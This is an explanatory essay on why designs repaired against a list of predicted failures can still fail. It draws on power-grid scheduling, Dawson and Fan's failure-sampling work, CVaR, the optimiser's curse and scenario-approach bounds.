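# Why designs optimised against predicted failures can look robust and still fail on heavy-tailed risks

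## Designs, disturbances and predicted failures

Robust design means choosing a system's settings so that it keeps working under conditions its designer does not control. Grid operators plan for the loss of a transmission line, and AI developers plan for users who try to get a language model to act against its safety training. Both fields use a method in which designers list ways the system could fail, change the design until it survives everything on the list, and report the result as robust.

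Designers work from a list of predicted failures because there are usually too many possible failures to check them all. A small grid with 20 lines, each either working or out, has 1,048,576 possible outage patterns, and one with 80 lines has more than 10²⁴. The resulting report covers only the failures on the list, but the system may also face failures that aren't on it.

### A grid scheduled before anything breaks

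The operator of an electricity grid has to schedule power plants before knowing what will go wrong. Training slides from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2020), describe a study it runs at 14:30 each day to decide which plants should be on in each hour of the next day. The inputs include a forecast of demand and a set of contingencies, which are the outages an operator plans for. Operators correct the plan afterwards. ERCOT repeats the study every hour, and according to the US energy regulator, FERC, regional operators update their dispatch every few minutes. But when a line trips, its power shifts onto the other lines at once, so the schedule already in force has to work for the new flows. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026), a paper on computing such schedules, says that voltages and flows may differ from one outage to the next, but a single generation schedule has to stay within limits in all of them.

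The notation comes mostly from *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023). The *design* x is what the designer can set, here the output and voltage of each generator. The *disturbance* y is what the designer cannot set, here the condition of every line. A simulator computes how the grid behaves under x and y, and the *cost* J(x, y) scores the result as a single number, where higher is worse. In Dawson and Fan's grid, the cost is the bill for generation plus heavy penalties for violating voltage or capacity limits. A *failure* is a cost above a threshold c fixed in advance.

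The same notation applies to systems very different from a grid. When Dawson and Fan design a system to keep a jet from hitting the ground, x is the roughly 1,800 weights of a small neural network and y is five numbers describing the aircraft's initial state. For a chatbot, x would be the model's weights and y a user's prompt.

Disturbances also have probabilities, written p(y). In the grid example, each line has a 5 per cent chance of being out, independently of the others. A design's *failure distribution* is p(y) restricted to the disturbances that make that design fail, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution differs between designs, so repairing a design changes it.

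### Predict, repair, repeat

The usual procedure starts from a reasonable first design. A search turns up disturbances under which that design does badly, and these make up the *predicted failure set*, a finite list y₁, …, yₙ. The designer then adjusts x to bring down the cost on the list, often by minimising the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x, y_i).$$

The search then has to run again. Dawson and Fan point out that once the design has changed to deal with the current failures, those failures are probably out of date. For example, a schedule that no longer depends on line 7 may now depend on line 12. The designer therefore alternates between search and repair, stopping when a round ends with no failure on the list above the threshold or when the computing budget runs out.

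Some lists have legal force. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines a "contingency list" as the contingencies that an operator simulates to test whether its grid respects its limits. The grid is in its "normal state" if it stays within those limits with nothing out of service and after any contingency on the list, allowing for the operator's available remedies. Whether a grid counts as normal therefore depends partly on which contingencies someone chose to list.

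### Adversaries

An *adversary* is any procedure that searches for disturbances that make a design fail. The word implies no malice. A person can play this role, and engineers have always used their knowledge of likely failures to guide a design, though Dawson and Fan argue that this gets harder as systems grow more complex.

The adversary is now more often a search algorithm. A simple one starts from a random pattern of outages, makes small changes that raise the cost, and stops when none raises it further. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also describes adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Over many runs against the system, such an adversary learns a rule for choosing the next disturbance from the current situation. This suits failures that build up over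 many steps, such as a near miss between two aircraft, but training can take a great many simulations and sometimes fails.

Adversaries also differ in whether they search for any failure or for the most probable one. On a power grid, an adversary that maximises severity alone is not much use, because it can simply take out every line. In a companion paper on power grids, *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, Dawson and Fan (2023) therefore score a disturbance by its severity plus the logarithm of its probability. If each line has a 5 per cent chance of being out and is otherwise working, every further outage lowers that logarithm by ln 19, or about 2.9, so the adversary adds an outage only when it raises the severity by more than that.

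### Average, worst case and tail

"Low cost" can mean several things when the disturbance is unknown. Write Y for a disturbance drawn at random from p(y). A designer who wants good typical performance minimises the average cost,

$$\mathbb{E}[J(x, Y)].$$

Roboticists who do this over random draws from an assumed distribution call it *domain randomisation*. A designer who wants a guarantee minimises the worst case instead,

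$$\max_{y} J(x, y).$$

*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022), a survey of such objectives, lists weaknesses of both the average and the worst case. The average lets excellent outcomes offset terrible ones, which is little help when a decision is taken only once. The worst case takes no account of how likely the possible outcomes are, and it is infinite for any cost with no upper limit, including one that is normally distributed.

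Between the two lie objectives that look at the tail, meaning the bad end of the distribution of costs. Pick a level β, say 0.8. The *quantile* at that level, which bankers call value-at-risk, is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β:

$$Q_\beta(x) = \min\{t : \Pr(J(x, Y) \le t) \ge \beta\}.$$

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, adds the average overshoot beyond that point, scaled up to the size of the tail:

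$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(x) = Q_\beta(x) + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, J(x, Y) - Q_\beta(x))\big].$$

In plain words it is the average cost in the worst 1 − β of cases, so β = 0.8 means the worst fifth. (Papers disagree about which of the two numbers to call the level, and it is worth checking before comparing their figures.)

An invented grid has seven lines, A to G, and one schedule. Only ten conditions can occur, all equally likely, and a cost above 10 is a failure.

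| Lines out | none | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | A and C | B and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 38 |

The costs add up to 80, so the average is 8. The worst case is 38. Eight of the ten costs are 7 or less, so the 0.8 quantile is 7. The last two conditions are the worst fifth, so CVaR is (12 + 38)/2 = 25. The formula gives the same value, 7 + 5 × (5 + 31)/10 = 25.

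A more cautious schedule keeps extra plants running. It costs 8 in each of the first eight conditions, then 11 and 13 in the last two. Its average of 8.8 and quantile of 8 are slightly worse than the previous schedule's, but its worst case of 13 and CVaR of 12 are far better. Both schedules fail in the same two conditions, so counting failures cannot separate them. Choosing by the quantile gives the wrong schedule, at least for anyone who minds the difference between 13 and 38, because the quantile does not reflect how high costs go beyond it. Royset gives a similar case with two decisions that have the same average. The first has a slightly lower 0.8 quantile (0.106 against 0.122), but the second has a much lower CVaR (0.230 against 0.404).

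There is a trap in the arithmetic. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile, which is fine for smooth distributions and wrong for short lists. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) opens with that definition, and on the table it would give (7 + 12 + 38)/3 = 19. A variant in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which applies CVaR to electricity grids, would give 28.5. The cost of 7 sits exactly on the boundary, and neither expression handles it properly. Both papers also state a formula that does work for lists,

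$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\, c_i - t) \Big\},$$

where cost cᵢ has probability pᵢ, and this returns 25.

CVaR can also be calculated as a worst-case average. Suppose the designer distrusts the probabilities and lets a sceptic multiply each of them by anything from 0 to 1/(1 − β), provided they still add up to one. With β = 0.8 the largest factor is 5, so the sceptic can raise the probability of any condition from 0.1 to 0.5. The most damaging choice puts half the weight on 12 and half on 38, for an average of 25, which equals the CVaR. Royset shows that the two calculations always agree. Minimising CVaR therefore gives some protection against mistaken probabilities, but none against a condition missing from the list, because multiplying its probability of zero by five still gives zero.

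### What a finite list leaves open

Suppose the operator had listed only the first eight conditions, which have at most one line out. The first schedule passes all eight. Its average on the list is 3.75, its worst case is 7 and its CVaR is 6.25, against true values of 8, 38 and 25. Switching from the average to the worst case does not help, because the operator still takes the maximum over the same eight conditions.

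A design's *overconfidence gap* is its risk on fresh disturbances minus the risk reported on its predicted failure set. For this schedule the gap is 4.25 if risk means the average, 18.75 if it means CVaR and 31 if it means the worst case. Two lines are out in a fifth of the invented cases. For comparison, in a grid of 20 lines, each with a 5 per cent chance of an outage, two or more are out about 26 per cent of the time. Real lines are much more reliable, so the share would be smaller, though those outages may be the damaging ones.

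Success on a finite list of disturbances has a clear implication for those not on it in one special case, when the designer finishes the design before drawing n disturbances at random from the true distribution. A design that fails with probability p then survives them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A design that fails a fifth of the time survives ten such tests about 11 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 tests without a failure.

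The prediction-and-repair loop does not meet those conditions. The designer has already used the list to shape the design, and an adversary chose the failures on it for their severity, so they are not a random sample. Surviving a very good adversary is still more impressive than surviving random draws, but the formula no longer applies. In Dawson and Fan's grid and drone experiments, designs survived every predicted failure and then did far worse on random test cases.

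Three kinds of error can make a design look more robust than it is. *Selection* error occurs when the optimiser fits the design to the same disturbances later used to test it. *Coverage* error occurs when the list leaves out disturbances that are both costly and reasonably likely under the assumed distribution. *Model* error occurs when the simulator or the assumed probabilities are wrong, so even a complete search would misjudge the real risks.

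They are easy to confuse, since each one ends with a design that looked safe and was not. One way to separate them is to measure the finished design's risk four times: on the original list (R₁), on a fresh list produced in the same way (R₂), on a large random sample from the assumed distribution (R₃), and in actual use (R₄). The total gap then splits exactly:

$$R_4 - R_1 = (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) + (R_4 - R_3).$$

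The brackets are, in order, selection, coverage and model error. This split is more bookkeeping than theory, and some terms can be negative. A strong adversary's fresh list can easily be harder than a random sample, which makes the coverage term negative when risk means the average. Still, the split shows what a given test can find. A million random simulations will reveal an overfitted design or a badly chosen list, but never a bad simulator.

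Dawson and Fan concede this last point about their own method, which can predict only the failures that the simulator models and needs the distribution of disturbances as an input. The event that prompted their work shows how much that input matters. In February 2021, according to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, unexpected cold set off failures across the Texas grid and left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power for days. If ten parts each fail independently with probability 5 per cent, the chance that they all fail together is about one in ten trillion, but a single cold front can disable all ten.

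## When every predicted failure is repaired and the design still fails

At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023, Dawson and Fan presented a new way to predict and repair failures, which they compared with two standard methods on three kinds of task. The two standard methods produced the grid and drone designs mentioned earlier, which survived every predicted failure and then did far worse on random tests.

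### Sampling failures instead of maximising them

The score introduced earlier, severity plus the logarithm of probability, is what Dawson and Fan call the *risk-adjusted cost*:

$$J_r(x, y) = J(x, y) + \log p(y).$$

A conventional adversary looks for the y with the highest score. Dawson and Fan instead draw disturbances at random, with probability proportional to

$$p(y)\,e^{J(x, y)}.$$

This weight is e raised to the risk-adjusted cost, so both approaches rank disturbances in the same order. But a sampler also returns lower-scoring disturbances, only less often. If two disturbances are equally likely to occur and one has a cost one unit higher, the sampler returns that one about 2.7 times as often. The formula has no threshold, so harmless disturbances keep some weight and the result is a softened version of the failure distribution.

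How much variety this gives depends on the scale of the costs. Under the first schedule for the invented grid, the two worst of the ten equally likely conditions cost 38 and 12. The worst gets e²⁶ times the weight of the next, or about 200 billion times, so the sampler would return it practically every time and do no better than a worst-case search. Multiplying every cost by 0.1 before taking the exponential changes the shares to about 75 per cent for the worst condition and 5.6 per cent for the next, and the eight harmless conditions share the rest. The method includes an optional factor of this kind, called *tempering*, which rises towards 1 during a run. Dawson and Fan found that they did not need it for any of their problems.

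They draw the repairs at random too. Given a list of predicted failures y₁, …, yₙ, a design's weight is

$$p(x)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x, y_i)\Big),$$

which favours designs with a low average cost on the list. Nothing about the design is really left to chance, and p(x) is there to express constraints. A generator setting outside its permitted range, for example, has probability zero.

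### The alternating algorithm

The algorithm goes back and forth between the two distributions:

1. Draw a set of candidate designs from p(x) and a set of disturbances from p(y). The grid runs use ten of each.
2. Hold the disturbances fixed and move every design through several random steps that favour a lower average cost on them.
3. Take the design that does best against the current disturbances, and move every disturbance through several random steps that favour a higher risk-adjusted cost for that design.
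4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds (100 for the grids, 50 for the drones), then return the best design and the latest disturbances.

The random steps come from *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the relative weights are known. In its simplest form, the sampler proposes a new point by adding a little noise to the current one. It always moves to the new point if the weight there is higher. If the new weight is a third of the old one, it moves with probability one third. After enough steps, the time spent in each region is roughly proportional to that region's weight.

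A faster version also pushes each step in the direction that raises the weight most steeply, which requires a simulator that a computer can differentiate. Computing the derivatives made each step two to three times slower, but on most of the tasks this version needed far fewer steps. Without the noise and the accept-or-reject rule, it would be ordinary gradient ascent, which climbs the nearest peak and stays there. Dawson and Fan do switch to plain gradient descent for the last few rounds (ten of the 100 on the grids), because leftover noise would make the final design slightly worse.

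### The tasks and the two baselines

In the search task, a team of robots sweeps an arena for hiders, and the design fails if any hider escapes detection. The disturbance is the set of paths the hiders take. In the formation task, drones fly to a goal through unknown wind while staying within radio range of each other. The design incurs one penalty for missing the goal and another that grows as the radio network nears splitting. The grid task is the scheduling problem already described, on networks with 14 and 57 *buses*, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet.

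| Task | Numbers in x | Numbers in y | Length of predicted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 6 seekers and 10 hiders | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Search, 12 seekers and 20 hiders | 120 | 200 | 10 |
| Formation, 5 drones | 30 | 1,280 | 5 |
| Formation, 10 drones | 100 | 1,280 | 5 |
| Grid, 14 buses and 20 lines | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| Grid, 57 buses and 80 lines | 98 | 80 | 10 |

The formation task has so many disturbance parameters because a small neural network describes the wind across the whole area. Five predicted failures have to represent every wind pattern the network can describe.

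One baseline applies domain randomisation to the risk-adjusted cost. The log p(y) term does not depend on x, so its average is the same for every design, and the baseline therefore minimises average cost.

The other baseline is adversarial gradient descent, which aims for

$$\min_x \max_y J_r(x, y).$$

The method keeps a set of designs and a set of disturbances, and alternates between moving the designs downhill and the disturbances uphill. This is close to Dawson and Fan's algorithm without the randomness. They gave every method the same population sizes and total number of samples, so the baselines did not do worse because they had less computing time.

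### The test on 100,000 random disturbances

For each method, Dawson and Fan compared the final design's cost on the failures that method had predicted with its cost on 100,000 disturbances drawn at random from p(y). If the method predicted failures well, their costs should fall near the top of the range of costs from the random disturbances.

On the formation and grid tasks, the failures predicted by both baselines had costs far below the worst found in random tests. Dawson and Fan write that the two methods "falsely indicate that all predicted failures have been successfully repaired", while the random tests showed a long tail of high costs. An engineer who looked only at the predicted failures would have approved either design. The new method's predicted failures did reach the worst costs in the random sample, whether or not it used derivatives.

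The domain randomisation result is the less surprising of the two, because a short random list of disturbances is unlikely to describe the tail. A list of five misses the worst 1 per cent of conditions 95 per cent of the time, and a list of ten misses it 90 per cent of the time, even before anyone fits a design to the list.

Gradient descent actively searches for failures, but it can miss the worst ones. MIT News reports that, on the power grids, conventional searches identified a single line as the weak point, while the sampler found that losing a second line as well could black out the whole network. A local search may stop at a fairly bad single outage because no small change makes things worse, even though a much worse combination exists.

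The grid's cost function may be a further reason, though Dawson and Fan do not test this. The penalties are zero until the grid breaks a voltage or power limit. Once a repair has brought the grid back within its limits for the listed outages, small changes to the lines barely affect the cost, so gradient ascent mainly increases log p(y), which moves the disturbances back towards normal operation. The list would then consist of mild conditions that the design handles easily, and every failure would be recorded as repaired.

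The search task has neither of these features. Moving a hider slightly further from the nearest seeker raises the cost slightly, so gradient descent nearly always has a slope to follow. All positions in the arena are equally likely, so log p(y) does not move the hiders towards any of them. Gradient descent found a useful set of failures on this task, but domain randomisation did not, presumably because hiders that wander at random are easier to find than hiders that evade.

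Domain randomisation, one of the baselines, sometimes reached a lower average cost than the new method. Dawson and Fan attribute this to its easier set of disturbances. It would also be expected because domain randomisation minimises the average under the same distribution that the test uses. On the search task, the new method's designs were slightly better than those from gradient descent but no better than those from domain randomisation. On the grids, the new method's designs cost more to run in good conditions but had much lighter tails, the same trade-off as the cautious schedule with extra plants running. The new method produced substantially better designs than both baselines only on the formation task. Dawson and Fan suggest that future methods might repair designs against a mixture of predicted failures and ordinary random conditions.

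The experiment measures R₁, the risk on the predicted list, and R₃, the risk on a large random sample. It does not report R₂, the risk on a fresh list made in the same way, so it gives only the sum of selection error and coverage error. The order of the steps helps a little in separating the two. In Dawson and Fan's algorithm, the last search comes after the last repair, so the final list is fairly fresh and the design has not been fitted to it. If the gradient descent baseline also ended with a search, its false all-clear on the grids would be mainly a coverage error.

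### Ten predicted failures and 80 lines

The larger grid has 80 lines, each with a 5 per cent chance of being out, so on average 80 × 0.05 = 4 lines are out at once. The number of ways to choose which four is

$$\binom{80}{4} = \frac{80 \times 79 \times 78 \times 77}{24} = 1{,}581{,}580.$$

All 80 lines are working in only 1.7 per cent of draws. Exactly four are out in about 20 per cent, but any particular four-line pattern comes up about once in 7.9 million draws, and the predicted list has room for only ten patterns.

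A short list could still be enough if the design had only a few distinct weaknesses and the list contained an example of each. Many patterns are harmless, and a schedule that copes with one bad pattern will usually cope with others like it.

Suppose that losing lines 7 and 12 together causes a blackout whatever the other lines are doing. Both are out in one draw in 400 (0.05²). Ten random draws have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including this failure, while 100,000 draws would include it about 250 times. Suppose also that the schedule has 20 such pairs, no two of which share a line, so it fails in about 4.9 per cent of draws. If the adversary fills its list with ten variations on lines 7 and 12, the designer repairs that one weakness and every failure on the list disappears, but the other 19 pairs still make the schedule fail in 4.6 per cent of draws.

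The variety of the predicted failures therefore matters more than their number. Ten examples from ten different pairs would have let the designer halve the failure rate, assuming the repairs created no new weaknesses.

### How far the result can be trusted

Dawson and Fan also tested two of their own designs on hardware: a small search task with three seekers and five hiders, and a robot arm that had to push a bottle aside without knocking it over. According to MIT News, the arm failed in the way the simulation had predicted and succeeded after the repair. That is encouraging, particularly as the simulator treats the bottle as a plain cylinder on a flat surface. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that it would miss a bottle catching on a bump in the table, and that it also predicts some falls that would not happen. But the baselines were tested only in simulation, and there were fewer than 100,000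 hardware tests.

The assumed distribution is a bigger problem for the grids. The simulated lines fail independently of each other, and they usually fail only partially. Each line gets a random number from a bell curve, which a smooth function converts into a fraction of the line's normal *admittance*, meaning how easily it carries current. A line counts as out when that fraction is below a half. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a typical line that is "out" keeps about 40 per cent of its admittance, and any given line loses more than nine tenths of it only about once in 16,000 draws. A real line that trips loses all of it. The count of 1,581,580 patterns is therefore a simplification of the simulator, which is itself a simplification of real lines. Dawson and Fan suggest, as future work, extending the method to guard against errors in the distribution.

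Dawson and Fan report a long tail based on their plots, without fitting a tail index. For the formation task, a heavy tail in the strict sense looks impossible, because the cost is bounded and a bounded cost cannot follow a power law. The connectivity part of the cost is 1/(λ₂ + 0.01), where λ₂ measures how well connected the drones are and falls to zero when the network splits. With non-negative link strengths, that term cannot exceed 100. The wind in the simulation has a maximum force, which limits how far the drones can miss the goal.

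The grid's cost has no such obvious ceiling, so its tail might be heavy, but a plot can't show whether it is. An exponential tail also looks long when the predicted failures all have low costs, and a sample of 100,000 would miss a one-in-a-million failure about 90 per cent of the time. The experiment establishes that many failures can remain after every failure on the list has been repaired, but not how bad the remaining ones could get.

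### Follow-up work

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) reran the same three tasks with 1,000 random test cases and called it "overconfidence" when a system remains vulnerable to other failures after its known ones are repaired. Much of the later work from Fan's laboratory is about a different weakness, the simulator.

Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) observe in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* that a simulator's predictions become unreliable when engineers only partly know how the real system behaves. They first search an imperfect model exhaustively for failures, then use some of a limited number of real trials to learn where the real system fails, and the rest to update that estimate. Their examples are a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block and a small racing car following a set line.

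Two years later, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) took up the same difficulty with researchers at NVIDIA in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. They pair a stand-in that is easy to test, such as a simulator, with a target system that is harder to test, and use a limited number of tests on the target to correct the stand-in's predictions. They then choose new test scenarios that look likely to fail and differ from those already tried. Across tasks in driving, object handling and four-legged walking, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive searches. For the object-handling task, the target was a second simulator rather than a real-world system. The method finds failures but does not repair the design, so it leaves open whether a repaired design would hold up any better.

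Lack of variety also remains a practical problem. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two failure-search methods to commercial driving software, which fails much less often than the standard driver models used in research. Its proposed future work includes preventing *mode collapse*, in which a search keeps returning the same few kinds of failure, and training on more scenarios to avoid overfitting.

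## Why the score on the predicted failures is too favourable

A poor search for failures may be much of the reason designs in Dawson and Fan's grid and drone experiments wrongly looked safe. But even if the list of predicted failures is unbiased, a designer who picks the design that scores best on it should expect that score to be too favourable. A short proof shows which assumptions matter.

### Deriving the overconfidence gap

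If risk means the worst case over all possible disturbances, the overconfidence gap (true risk minus reported risk) can never be negative. The list y₁, …, yₙ is a subset of those disturbances, and enlarging a set can raise its maximum but can't lower it. So for every design x,

$$\max_{i} J(x, y_i) \le \max_{y} J(x, y).$$

This holds for all designs, including the one that looks best against the listed failures. It doesn't depend on any assumption about probability, so it holds whether the list is random or chosen by an adversary.

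A design's average cost on a list of predicted failures can be higher or lower than its true average cost. A list of ten violent storms, for example, would give a higher average than ordinary weather. The first premise is therefore that the designer draws the list at random from the distribution the design will face. Let R(x) be the true average cost of a design x, and R̂(x) its average cost on the list. For any design fixed before the draw, the expected value of R̂(x) is then R(x).

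The second premise is that the designer picks the design x̂ with the lowest average on the list. Then R̂(x̂) ≤ R̂(x) for every x, and averaging over all the lists that might have come up gives E[R̂(x̂)] ≤ R(x). That includes the truly best design, and no design has a lower true risk than the best one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R(\hat x)] \;\le\; \min_x R(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat x)].$$

The distance between the two ends is the expected overconfidence gap. It is zero only if some design is best, or tied for best, on practically every list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the left-hand inequality from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains intuitively that a designer who should hedge against every possible disturbance hedges only against those in the sample.

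The proof also covers CVaR. The formula given earlier for CVaR is the minimum over t of an average, so a designer who minimises it on a list fits both x and t to that list. Calculating CVaR fits t even if nobody has optimised the design, so CVaR calculated from a random sample is too low on average in that case too.

The first premise fails when an adversary chooses the disturbances. If the adversary drew them from a fixed distribution of its own, the proof would still show that selection error (R₂ − R₁) is non-negative on average, but this result would not cover risk under the real distribution. In the prediction-and-repair loop, the adversary's choices also change with the design, so even this limited result needs a separate argument.

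### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value, making independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the chosen one is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it would be too high by about 2.04.

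Sampling noise is as likely to make one of these estimates too high as too low, and it averages out over many repetitions. The optimiser's curse persists because the analyst keeps choosing options whose errors happen to be favourable. A fresh test of the chosen option removes this bias, although the new result will still be noisy.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, but it shrinks only slowly as that option's lead grows. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007. At two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21.

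Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. Before comparing options, the analyst moves each estimate towards the prior average, the value that seemed plausible before estimating. If true values vary across options about as much as the estimates err, the correction halves each estimate's distance from that average. When the estimates are equally noisy and every option has the same prior, the correction makes the forecast more modest but leaves the ranking unchanged.

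### Twenty designs and 100 tests

Suppose that 20 designs each fail 1 per cent of the time, and each gets 100 independent tests. A given design passes all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.366)^{20} \approx 0.9999.$$

About seven designs will pass all 100 tests. The designer picks one of them and reports no failures, although the design's failure rate is still 1 per cent.

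If the designer had picked one design before testing, its observed failure rate would equal the true rate on average. It would have no failures 37 per cent of the time, one failure 37 per cent of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. A perfect record is therefore better evidence for a design chosen in advance, where 100 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. But if all 20 candidates had a failure rate of 3 per cent, at least one would still have a perfect record about 62 per cent of the time.

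*A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) defines *out-of-sample disappointment* as the probability that a decision's true risk exceeds the risk predicted from the data. The overconfidence gap measures how far the prediction falls below the true risk. In the example, the probability of disappointment is 37 per cent for the design picked in advance, whose expected gap is zero, and 99.99 per cent for the best of 20.

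To limit disappointment, Sutter and colleagues use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which scores each decision by its highest risk under any distribution within a set distance of the data. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the data arise, it gives the lowest predicted risk of any method whose disappointment shrinks at a chosen exponential rate as data accumulate.

A simpler fix is to take the sample average and subtract a fixed safety margin from the predicted gain. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, show that this works badly when gains have a heavy tail. With a tail index of 2, ten times as much data makes an over-optimistic estimate only about ten times less likely. (Their extreme values are gains, which can inflate an average. Extreme costs are a different problem, since a short list usually contains none.)

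### More tests and more flexible designs

Further testing shrinks the gap slowly. If the 20 designs all still fail 1 per cent of the time and the designer picks the one with the lowest observed rate, the results are:

| Tests per design | Chance that at least one design passes every test | Average lowest failure rate observed | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 0.00% | 1.00 |
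| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.46% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.82% | 0.18 |

Between the last two rows, the number of tests increases tenfold and the gap shrinks by a factor of about three, close to the square root of ten. The gap is exactly proportional to 1/√n in a two-option example in *Coarse Personalization* (2022). The chance of some over-optimism need not fall at all. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that it does not vanish as the sample grows, and in this example it stays close to 100 per cent even with 10,000 tests.

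Flexibility works in the opposite direction. Suppose the designer can choose among m designs. One that fails at least a fraction ε of the time passes n random tests with probability at most e^(−εn), so the chance that any such design passes is at most m times that. To keep this chance below δ, the designer needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln m\right).$$

For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the formula gives 300 tests for one design and 600 for 20. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of settings. The jet controller in Dawson and Fan's work has roughly 1,800 weights. If a computer stores each as a 32-bit number, ln m is about 40,000 and the formula gives about four million tests.

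That figure is pessimistic because it treats every possible network as a separate chance to pass by luck, when similar designs succeed and fail together. If all 20 designs in the example failed under exactly the same disturbances and were scored on the same list of 100, choosing among them would make no difference to the score, and the chance of a perfect record would fall back to 37 per cent.

### The scenario approach

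The most serious objection to this argument is a theorem showing that a designer can sometimes optimise a design against a list of disturbances and trust the result without a second round of tests. The theorem applies to a method in which the designer draws N disturbances at random, called scenarios, and finds the best design that meets its requirements in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, credit the method to Calafiore and Campi (2005, 2006).

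A sea wall shows why this can work. The designer wants the lowest wall that would have held back each of 99 floods, so the wall is as high as the highest flood. If floods are independent draws from one distribution, the next flood is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of overtopping the wall, whatever the distribution is.

Only one of the 99 floods determined the wall's height. The designer could delete the other 98 and get the same wall, so they behave much like new tests. In a *convex* problem with d design variables and N scenarios, at most d scenarios determine the solution in this way, and the average probability that a new disturbance breaks the requirements is at most d/(N + 1). A problem is convex if blending two acceptable designs always gives another acceptable design, at a cost no higher than the same blend of their costs.

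An average over possible lists is little comfort to someone with an unlucky list. The main theorem therefore has two parameters. If

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

then, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the list, the design violates its requirements in at most a fraction ε of all cases. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million,

$$N \ge 200 \times (13.816 + 10) = 4{,}763.1,$$

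so the designer needs 4,764 scenarios. (An exact version of the condition, which Campi and colleagues also give, needs only about 3,260.) Reducing β to one in a trillion raises 4,764 to just 7,527, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing ε is expensive: a tenth of the violation rate takes ten times as many scenarios.

Campi and colleagues apply the theorem to a controller with two settings for a system whose parameters are uncertain. The optimiser chooses both settings and a third variable, the worst-case cost, which it makes as low as the scenarios allow. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they draw 5,206 scenarios and report a worst cost of 1.16. The true worst case may be higher, as the inequality for maxima implies, but the theorem makes it nearly certain that the controller will exceed 1.16 in at most 1 per cent of cases.

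The bound holds for any distribution, which is why *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) relies on it. However, it depends on d. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) notes that some convex problems meet the standard bound exactly, so no tighter bound can hold for every convex problem, and derives margin-based bounds that do not depend explicitly on d.

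Even when a result holds for "any distribution", the scenarios and the future disturbances must come from the same one. Campi and colleagues say that the probabilities sometimes only express how important the designer considers different conditions. In that case, a violation rate of 1 per cent does not predict how often the system will fail.

### When an adversary writes the list

The flood argument works because the next flood is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, but an adversary doesn't draw its disturbances that way. If it searches only near a flood of three metres, it can return 99 floods of about that height, and a wall that survives them all may still be too low for a fifth of real floods. If it finds the highest possible flood, a wall that survives it will never fail. We can't tell from the number of floods which case applies.

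Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025), in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design*, encountered this problem at NASA. They optimised an aircraft wing with nine design variables to avoid excessive stress and *flutter*, an instability in which the airflow amplifies the wing's vibrations. One design met both requirements in all 50 of its random scenarios but failed in 1.6 per cent of 10,000 test cases. They attribute this to overfitting. Even if the design problem were convex, the scenario formula would give an upper bound of 48 per cent on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, because 50 scenarios are very few for nine variables.

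They then strengthened the list in two rounds, first with harder versions of four existing scenarios and then with 17 new scenarios in which the repaired wing failed. The final wing had no failures in 10,000 test cases. But Crespo and colleagues warn that once discovered failures are added to the list, it no longer consists of independent draws, and that this "invalidates the scenario-based bounds". Unless the last test used a fresh sample, its result partly measures how the wing handles disturbances that were used to design it.

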